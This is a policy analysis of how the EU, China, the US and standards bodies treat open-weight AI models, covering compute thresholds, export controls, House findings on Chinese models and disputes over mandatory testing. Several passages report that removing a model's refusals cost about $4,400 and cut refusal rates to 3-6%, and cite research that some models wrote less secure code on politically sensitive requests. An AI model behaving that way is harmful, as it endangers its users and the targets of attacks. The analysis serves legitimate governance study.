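K3's licence disqualifies it from the EU's open-source exemption. Moonshot's threshold is based on revenue, whereas the Commission's example is based on the number of users. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also lists mandatory commercial licences for certain uses as disqualifying, and a compulsory agreement for hosts is very close to that. Requiring large products to display the name "Kimi K3" would probably be acceptable as a form of credit. Llama 4, Devstral 2 and MiniMax M2.7 would not qualify for similar reasons.

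The last condition depends on how much computing the developer used. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights a model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. DeepSeek reported 37 billion weights in use per token and 14.8 trillion tokens for the model underlying R1:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

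That is a third of the threshold, and the later training that turned this model into R1 added comparatively little. R1 also came out before the rules took effect, so DeepSeek has until August 2027 to comply with whatever duties remain.

K3's training compute can only be roughly estimated. Its predecessor, K2, uses 32 billion of its one trillion weights for each token. If K3 uses the same share of its 2.8 trillion weights, that is about 90 billion, and its training would pass 10^25 operations after about 19 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 could be above or below that threshold.

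If K3 is below the threshold, Moonshot could regain the exemption by switching to the plain MIT licence. It has little reason to, because agreements with large hosts are probably worth far more to it than not having to prepare two sets of documents and appoint a European representative. If K3 is above the threshold, it would not be exempt under either licence.

### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

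The EU does not exempt open models from safety obligations if they could cause harm on a large scale. The developer must evaluate the model, manage its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against intruders, whatever the licence.

The developer may argue that its model is less capable than its training suggests, but the duties apply while the European Commission considers the argument. The Commission will not accept safeguards as grounds for exempting a model from the category. This is especially sensible for open-weight models, since anyone can remove their safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It will probably need this power more often as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computing.

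Several of these duties suit hosted models better than open-weight ones. A company that publishes weights cannot monitor incidents on other people's machines, and protecting the weights from theft is pointless once they are public. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice accepts that monitoring is difficult and instead recommends safeguards before release and clear warnings to businesses that build on the model. The Act also lets the Commission request that a developer withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, a withdrawal or recall would stop only new downloads from the developer's own page.

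People who modify a published model fall largely outside these rules. The guidelines treat a modifier as a new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Removing safeguards takes far less. American investigators estimated that it would cost about $4,400 for a leading Chinese model. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that buys about 3 × 10^21 operations, roughly a thousandth of the one-third threshold for a model trained with 10^25 operations. The Commission could still argue that a model without refusals poses significantly more systemic risk, since compute is only an indicator, but under its own rule of thumb the modifier would not count as a new provider.

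The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, but Freshfields expects its AI Office to begin with informal cooperation. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, changed other parts of the Act in 2026, but the official text as of 27 July shows no change to Article 53.

### China's support for open release and its draft export controls

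China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. According to Özcan and colleagues, the rules deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with the dangers specific to advanced AI.

The Chinese state supports open models through industrial policy. The US House Homeland Security Committee quotes a directive from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also reports that leading Chinese developers cover heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The committee is a hostile source, but the Chinese state press also presents open release as national policy. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026) describes China's strategy as open and inclusive, and says it welcomes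 companies from every country.

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

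Public technology is exempt because a state cannot control the export of files that are already widely available. First releases matter more, because the model is not yet public. If a new model used a listed technology, its developer might need an export licence before uploading it. That requirement would let the government stop an open release it didn't like, even if officials normally granted licences quickly.

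The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or APIs. This is almost the reverse of the American order against Anthropic in June, which treated foreigners' use of a hosted model as an export. Under the draft, an engineer in Toronto could keep using a restricted Chinese model hosted in Beijing but might not be able to download it.

Easier licences for open-source exports suit the aim of spreading Chinese technology better than that of preventing misuse, for which hosted access is safer. The draft suggests that Beijing wants to keep the influence it gets from open models and gain the option to withhold the most valuable ones.

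### From encouragement to alarm in Washington

The White House encouraged open models in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The plan argued that they benefit start-ups, universities and organisations with sensitive data, and that American open models could become global standards. It let developers decide whether to publish their models and proposed giving researchers better access to computing power.

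Sixteen months later, two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives concluded that the United States still lacked a competitive open model. Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China published their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November 2026. They had examined how American companies use Chinese open-weight models and whether, as the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) puts the question, businesses must choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives much of the evidence behind their five findings:

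1. American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, but much of this use is hard to track, because a download creates no contract with the developer. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading site over the preceding year.
2. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best closed ones. The highest American open-weight model in a recent ranking came tenth, behind six Chinese models.
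3. Much of the Chinese developers' apparent progress came from distilling American models. A joint advisory by the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA on 8 September accused six developers of doing this on an industrial scale, probably with their government's knowledge.
4. The Chinese state uses open release, public money and low prices to make other countries dependent, and its developers have begun to charge for that dependence.
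5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss important differences in how they behave.

#### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The chairs gave three companies as examples. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, used a Moonshot model in Composer 2 without disclosing it.

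These cases support the first two findings well because they show large companies using Chinese models for everyday work in ways that spending records and product names would not reveal. But they are three chosen examples, and $5,000 is a low threshold for a company of DoorDash's size, so some of the 25 families may be little more than experiments.

The chairs compare the trend with the spread of telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later paid $5 billion to remove it. The comparison is weakened by the fact that replacing a model requires no physical work on cell towers, and by DoorDash's evidence. The company said replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could drop most of the others almost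 immediately.

The comparison with Huawei equipment works better for hidden use. An inspector can recognise a Huawei radio, but a Chinese model is harder to identify once a company has fine-tuned it, renamed it and sold it inside another product. A business may therefore not know that it depends on one until something goes wrong.

The committees acknowledge that running the weights in the United States also greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Airbnb depends on Alibaba mainly for the next version. Alibaba could withhold that version or license it on worse terms, and it might need permission to export it if Beijing's draft controls take effect.

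#### The evidence of danger

The chairs report that an American frontier developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. The standards agency NIST judged it the most capable open-weight model in this field so far. Bot Mutiny reports that the model refused about 95% of harmful requests at first, and between 3% and 6% after the modification, which cost an estimated $4,400.

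The chairs conclude that one can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They report that the model matched one that was five months old, so their evidence shortens the estimated lag by about a month. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months dates from October, so it is compatible with this. Removing the safeguards cost less than a used car, and this finding matters more than the change in the estimated lag.

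The report also cites independent research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. If the finding is correct, this behavior endangers the people who use the models rather than the targets of criminals. It could be deliberate or a side effect of training the models to avoid those subjects, and a buyer would want to know about it either way.

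#### What the chairs recommend

The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairs want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They would keep Chinese-developed models out of federal systems and contract work, with a narrow procedure for exceptions, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also want the government to test Chinese models systematically. The chairs asked President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing and to direct agencies to buy their products, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

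The administration was considering a milder measure that would require American companies to publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage companies from using the models without a new restriction that might anger industry or Beijing. Trump had met President Xi in Shenzhen that week.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thinks companies will "ignore security and safety issues" if that lowers their initial costs (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). If he is right, disclosure alone will change little unless customers care about what is disclosed. A purchasing rule would be stronger, because a contractor seeking federal money would have to check its software for Chinese models, including any inside products it bought from others.

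### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

A bill to promote American open models, sponsored by Rep. Gabe Evans, a Republican from Colorado, was already before the House. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* dates its introduction to 27 August 2026. It passed a subcommittee five days later, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), from Evans's office.

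The bill directs the Commerce Department to find and address barriers to adopting American open models. The department would also assess leading models from foreign adversaries for accuracy, censorship, and risks to data, supply chains and national security, including help with chemical or biological weapons. It would publish the results with a comparison of price, ability and adoption.

Global Times accused the bill's supporters of double standards, because the bill promotes American models and publicises only the risks of foreign ones. The part about risks is fair. The risk assessments, as Evans describes them, would leave out American models, but a published American model would be just as dangerous as a foreign one with the same ability to help someone make a weapon.

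The bill counts a model as a qualified open model only if American persons develop it and make it available, and it excludes models from "covered nations" or companies they control. The EU's exemption depends on the licence, not the developer's nationality. A model like Composer 2 would be hard to classify under the bill if its maker published the weights, because a Chinese company began the model and an American company finished it.

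The bill would not restrict anyone's use of a Chinese model, and it was far from becoming law. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### State laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have laws that already bind frontier developers or will from January 2027. These laws affect companies that publish open weights, though open weights are not their subject.

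California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, so publishing weights requires the same transparency report as launching a chatbot. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

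New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it has the same revenue threshold, requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

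Suppose Meta publishes the weights of a model above the Californian threshold. It must first explain how it assessed the risks, and from 2028 an auditor can check whether it followed its own rules. If a criminal later uses the model to attack a water company, Meta may learn of it only from the news, so the reporting deadlines are of little use. These duties don't require Meta to get a government licence before publication.

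The thresholds also exclude many of the models that worry federal policymakers. By the rough estimate above, Kimi K3 used about a tenth of the computing needed to fall under California's law. Even if the law covered a Beijing company's model, the company might ignore an order from California. State law therefore applies mainly to large American companies, including those that publish weights, and may not cover the strongest open-weight models that Americans download.

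In June, House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan presented a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would override some state laws, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

### Whether a restriction hands the market to another country

Opponents of restrictions often argue that a country that limits its own open models only helps its rivals. The July 2026 industry letter, in the copy published by Microsoft (2026), presents open models as a choice about American leadership, and its signatories warned that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". The argument depends on foreign developers publishing models about as good as those withheld, and on users switching to them. If both happened, the restricting country would lose customers and influence, and the dangerous ability would become public anyway.

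The assumption about substitutes is strong for abilities that Chinese open models already have. An American ban on publishing a model no better than Kimi K3 would protect hardly anyone, because attackers could use K3. The assumption is weaker for models that only American companies can make. If Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, as most estimates suggest, a rule keeping the best American models closed would delay the public release of their hacking abilities by about that long. Some defenders can use such a delay well, as Mozilla did when it had early access to Claude Mythos Preview.

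The claim about losing the market fits recent history less well. Chinese models were the three most used in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to The Jerusalem Post. On the software platform Vercel, open-weight models, led by several Chinese ones, handled 54% of the text on 25 August. No American law forbade companies to publish weights at the time, and federal policy encouraged them to. American developers kept their best models closed because they earn more that way, and customers chose Chinese models because they were cheap and good enough. Lifting restrictions cannot win back customers who left for those reasons, though a new restriction could still make things worse.

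How much harm a restriction does depends on how broad it is. Airbnb can answer its guests with a model that can't break into networks. A rule that applied only above a high level of dangerous ability would leave models such as Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron free to compete for that kind of work. The rule would do more harm in programming, one of the most valuable uses of AI, because programming is hard to separate from hacking.

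A restriction on American developers alone puts them at a disadvantage in every market. The EU's duties apply to anyone who supplies the EU market, so a French company and a Chinese one face the same rules there, and the EU does not favour foreign developers over its own. Foreign developers may respond by withholding a product, as Meta did with Llama 4's multimodal models, which leaves European users without it.

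Barring American businesses from using Chinese models would give American developers more customers at home without making their models more attractive in Brazil or Indonesia. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) warned that pressure on companies like DoorDash would raise costs for American businesses and consumers. They have an interest in saying so, but a company that has to give up a cheaper product usually does pay more.

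The same argument applies to China. If it stopped its developers from publishing their best weights, foreign customers would have reason to switch to other models, and American open models would gain. The easier procedure for open-source exports suggests that Chinese officials took this risk seriously, although they still drafted controls.

### Dependence and danger call for different rules

The House report combines the fear that American companies will depend on Chinese models with the fear that anyone can use those models to do serious harm, but either fear can apply to a model without the other.

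| | Little dangerous ability | Strong hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight model | Dependence: Airbnb's Qwen assistant | Both: Z.ai's newest model |
| American open-weight model | Neither: Muse Glimmer | Danger: an American equivalent of Z.ai's model |

Dependence on a supplier's model is a problem for the buyer, and it grows with the number of buyers. It is more serious when buyers can't switch quickly, don't know which model they are using, or need the supplier's next version. An old copy that works well creates little dependence if its owner can replace it in a week, wherever it came from. Sensible remedies include a list of the models inside each product, tests for hidden faults, a second supplier for essential systems, and affordable models from a friendlier country.

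A model's dangerous abilities threaten people other than its users. The risk depends on what the model can do without its safeguards and how well the likely targets can defend themselves, and the developer's nationality is not a useful guide to it. The remedies are to test modified copies before a model is published, limit the release of models that fail, and improve defences against those already public. Keeping Z.ai's model out of federal contracts may protect the contractors from its faults, but it doesn't stop a criminal group from using the model.

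The quickest way to reduce dependence on Chinese models would be to publish equally capable American ones, but if those matched Z.ai's model in hacking, attackers would have another tool. OpenAI's results with gpt-oss give no reason to think that the American models' safeguards would be much harder to remove. An American open-weight programme could largely avoid this problem by concentrating on price, reliability and ordinary business tasks, and by testing each model for dangerous abilities before publishing it.

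The EU's systemic-risk rules address danger regardless of a developer's nationality, but do nothing to reduce Europe's dependence on American and Chinese developers. The American bill and most of the chairs' recommendations would do more to reduce dependence, but an American company that publishes a dangerous model would face no federal test under the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. The voluntary federal framework of August 2026 does not cover open weights.

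## Standards bodies and attempts at agreement

A national law on open weights binds only the developers its government can reach. Technical standards and international declarations could apply more widely, because companies anywhere can adopt them and regulators can later write them into law. By December 2026, these efforts had produced common methods and several voluntary promises, but no agreed rule on when a developer may publish a frontier model's weights.

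### What consensus means to a standards body

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards on subjects from shipping containers to information security. Their members are national standards bodies. Their joint AI committee, SC 42, met in Singapore in April 2026 with experts from more than 35 countries, including the United States and China.

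These committees work by consensus. The 2026 ISO/IEC directives define consensus as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee must also try to consider everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments.

This requirement is weaker than unanimity. An objection counts as sustained only if its supporters raise it at a minuted meeting, maintain it, and represent an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection meets these conditions. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but if they fail, they may record it and carry on. The objectors can appeal but have no veto.

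National bodies then vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating countries voted, a standard for releasing model weights could pass by 23 votes to 7 with both the United States and China voting against it. It would be of little use, since most frontier developers are in those two countries and could ignore it.

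European and American officials use the word "consensus" in much the same sense. Nottingham, a specialist in internet standards, quotes an EU regulation with nearly the same definition as ISO's, and a US government circular that describes it as "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity".

### Standards take longer than models

The ISO/IEC directives set the length of each consultation and vote.

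| Step | Usual period |
|---|---|
| Vote on whether to start the project | 12 weeks |
| Comments on the committee's draft | 8 weeks |
| First vote by national bodies | 12 weeks |
| Vote on the final draft | 6 weeks |

These periods add up to 38 weeks, not counting the time to write the draft and revise it after each round of comments. Committees can skip some steps, but many projects take years. ISO/IEC cancels a project that has not reached the final stage after 36 months, unless the committee gets its one extension of up to 12 months.

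OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, previewed GPT-5.6 Sol in June and launched GPT-6 Astra in September. At that rate of about one model every two months, OpenAI would release some 18 models during a 36-month standards project. A standard that set a pass mark on a particular hacking test could be obsolete before it was published. It would last longer if it instead specified how to conduct such a test, for example by first fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals.

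ISO/IEC also has faster options. A committee can publish a technical specification on a subject that is still developing after a single eight-week vote on the draft. If the need is urgent, it can issue a publicly available specification, which may adopt a document from another organisation. A committee could in principle adopt parts of Z.ai and Concordia AI's zone framework for open weights this way. But the directives allow competing specifications on the same subject, so supporters and opponents of open release could each get their own.

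### What the standards bodies have produced

SC 42 has no standard on release decisions. ISO's June 2026 list of the committee's published and draft standards includes no title about publishing weights or widening access in stages. The three closest projects were still drafts: guidance on the risks of generative AI, a specification for red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and a framework for describing machine-learning models. The first two could help a developer gather evidence before a release, but their titles do not suggest that they will specify what results should stop the release.

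The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. The European Commission asked for these standards in May 2023, and the first, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management, the procedures a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its products. The standard became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, but not the release of general-purpose models.

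That first standard took more than three years even though the two bodies had tried to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus. Their concern was reasonable, because a small group works faster partly because it hears fewer objections.

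Standards for general-purpose models will take longer still. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission wanted to test its voluntary code of practice first. Companies might therefore lack legal certainty until at least 2030.

In the United States, NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that covers AI in general. NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, revised in January 2025, is more relevant to release decisions because it advises developers to assess the risk of misuse before deployment. NIST's testing centre, CAISI, also evaluates what models can do, and has tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability, for example. Such results could inform a release decision, but they do not establish what level of ability should rule out publishing a model.

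The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published reports on testing for dangerous capabilities and on the parts of a safety framework. The reports help companies compare methods, but the Forum's members still choose their own thresholds. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has addressed open models more directly. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee recommends that developers of open models work with open-source communities on rules for disclosing risks, prohibiting certain uses and assigning security duties.

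None of these bodies has set a risk threshold for open-weight models, although a preliminary report by a United Nations scientific panel, which Tse and colleagues cite, calls shared thresholds urgent.

### What governments and companies have agreed

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The signatories included OpenAI and Anthropic, and also Meta, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), which publish model weights.

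Companies with such different business models could sign because each would choose its own thresholds and the promise had no separate test for open weights. The results were uneven. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that Mistral had published only a framework for screening users' inputs, with no further testing of its models' capabilities.

The Paris summit of February 2025 was more favourable to openness and less specific about danger. Its declaration, which had 64 signatories, endorsed open-source AI for the public. Özcan and colleagues note that it did not distinguish advanced models from other AI. A government that supported releasing a small translation model but opposed releasing frontier weights could therefore still sign it.

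The United States and Britain did not sign, but this is poor evidence that they opposed open models. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and neglected national security. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit, and the White House endorsed open models five months later.

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 focused on spreading the benefits of AI. Its declaration, which the United States and Britain did endorse, described open-source applications as useful where appropriate. That wording leaves each government to decide where such applications are appropriate, and the declaration set no condition for publishing a frontier model.

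The *International AI Safety Report* is an attempt to agree on evidence instead of policy. Delegations from 30 countries contributed to the January 2025 edition, which had a chapter on open-weight models. Tse and colleagues cite several findings of the 2026 edition:

- The benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk of releasing weights.
- Small increases in risk can add up over successive releases.
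- Training methods that make safeguards harder to remove are promising, but developers have not yet made them robust.

Both sides of the dispute can accept these findings, because "may outweigh" does not commit anyone to a view about a particular model. This caution is appropriate in a report meant to summarise the science, but it means that a government cannot settle a release decision by citing the report.

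#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's code is much more detailed than the summit declarations. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies, researchers and civil society. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was open for comments until 30 March, and the final version followed on 10 July. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

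The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory must define tiers of risk, state which risks it considers acceptable and why, and describe the safeguards that each tier requires. It must also estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached. Before putting a model on the market, it must carry out a full risk assessment and add safeguards if the risks are unacceptable. The signatory gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework.

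The code standardises the procedure and lets each developer propose its own threshold. This made it easier for companies with different frameworks to sign, and it suits a field where nobody knows the right threshold. But two signatories could follow the code carefully and reach opposite decisions about publishing the same weights. The AI Office can question a developer's reasons, though the code gives it no common threshold to apply.

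Openness comes up mainly where a safeguard no longer makes sense for an open model. For example, a developer must protect a model's weights against theft only until it publishes them.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign, arguing in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act. None of the leading Chinese developers signed either. The code therefore has little influence over the companies that publish most of the strongest open-weight models, although the Act still applies to models they supply in the EU.

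### Five kinds of disagreement

These texts are vague partly because the parties disagree about words, facts, values, interests and authority. A process that can resolve one kind of disagreement may be useless for another.

Meta called Llama open source, and the OSI said it was not. Both knew what Meta had published but disagreed about the term, so testing the model would not have settled the dispute. People can settle such disputes by adopting a definition for a stated purpose, as the Commission did for its exemption, or by dropping the label and listing the parts a developer has released. SC 42's planned framework for describing models might make such lists easier to compare.

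Amodei and the signatories of the July letter disagree about whether wide access to hacking ability helps defenders more than attackers. An experiment could narrow this factual dispute. Testing centres such as AISI and CAISI could give the same open-weight model to teams of defenders and attackers working on copies of the same software, and count the repairs and break-ins over several months. Both sides would have to agree on the measurements beforehand, or the losing side could reject the result.

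**Values.** People who agree on how likely a release is to cause a disaster and how much good it would do can still disagree about whether to go ahead. Özcan and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer, while Tse and colleagues accept that developers with different tolerances for risk will reach different conclusions about the same model. The OECD notes that countries may also differ in what they count as a marginal risk or benefit. A clinic with an unreliable internet connection, for instance, gains more from a model it can run locally than a well-connected clinic does. Legislatures already decide how much risk to accept from chemical plants and medicines, and voters can remove their members, but a standards committee has no comparable mandate.

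Agreement can also fail because interests differ. A start-up may oppose compulsory outside audits because of their cost, even if it agrees that they are useful. More evidence of danger won't change that, but negotiation might. A government could win the start-up's support by paying for the audits or basing the fees on revenue.

A court or Congress could settle whether the US Commerce Department has the authority to treat foreigners' use of a hosted model as an export, as the department did in its June order against Anthropic. But because no court could settle whether an American agency may test a Chinese model before its release in China, the US and Chinese governments would need a treaty or an arrangement to accept each other's tests.

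Many disputes belong to more than one of these kinds. The European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission about the transparency of the committee that writes the AI Act standards. The Commission had replied that only participants receive the committee's minutes and list of participants, citing data protection and copyright as reasons for not publishing the minutes. Publishing both would help outsiders see whose interests the committee represents, but it would not settle whether a private body should have so much influence over what a law requires in practice.

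### Whether testing is "close to a consensus"

In the July statement published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, was "close to a consensus". He cited the Trump administration's recent moves in that direction and industry proposals to test the most capable models, open or closed, from any country.

The weaker claim that developers should test their most capable models before release has wide support. EU law requires such testing for models with systemic risk. OpenAI and Meta promise it in their own frameworks, and Z.ai helped write rules that call for it. The signatories of the July letter opposed "premature restrictions", which is compatible with testing. But there is less agreement on which models to test and what should follow from the results.

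| Question | EU AI Act | US framework of August 2026 | Anthropic's proposals | Zone framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is testing compulsory? | Yes, for systemic risk | No | Yes | No, developers adopt the rules voluntarily |
| Does it cover open weights? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, and only those |
| Which models need the strictest treatment? | Those above a computing threshold or designated by the Commission | Those that reach a classified level of hacking ability | "Sufficiently capable" ones | Those that exceed the best closed models |
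| Who can stop a release? | The Commission can request withdrawal | Nobody, under the framework itself | The government | The developer |

The clearest evidence against Amodei's claim comes from the American administration. It followed the August framework with another voluntary agreement in September, and opponents in the Senate blocked a bill for mandatory review. This is sustained opposition on a substantial issue from an important part of the interests concerned, which ISO's definition of consensus rules out. The leading Chinese developers have not accepted compulsory outside tests either. Z.ai supports testing by developers themselves, which is a much smaller concession.

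Even people who want open models tested disagree about thresholds. Tse and colleagues set a lower threshold in advance for models with published weights, while Amodei wants to use tests to find out whether open models are riskier. Including maliciously fine-tuned copies in the tests would bring the two positions closer, since the results would then reflect part of the added danger. The remaining disagreement is partly factual, about how much ability an attacker could still draw out of the weights, and partly a value judgement about how large a safety margin to leave for attacks that nobody has tried.

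The dispute over stopping a release is mainly about who should have the authority to do it. Anthropic would give that authority to the government, while the zone framework leaves it with the developer.

A technical specification for testing modified copies of a model would not require anyone to settle these questions first. Anthropic, Z.ai, CAISI and the EU's AI Office could use the same procedure and compare results while disagreeing about who may block a release. However, the specification could not set a common limit. American and Chinese developers would face the same limit only if their governments agreed on it and on how each could check that the other enforced it.
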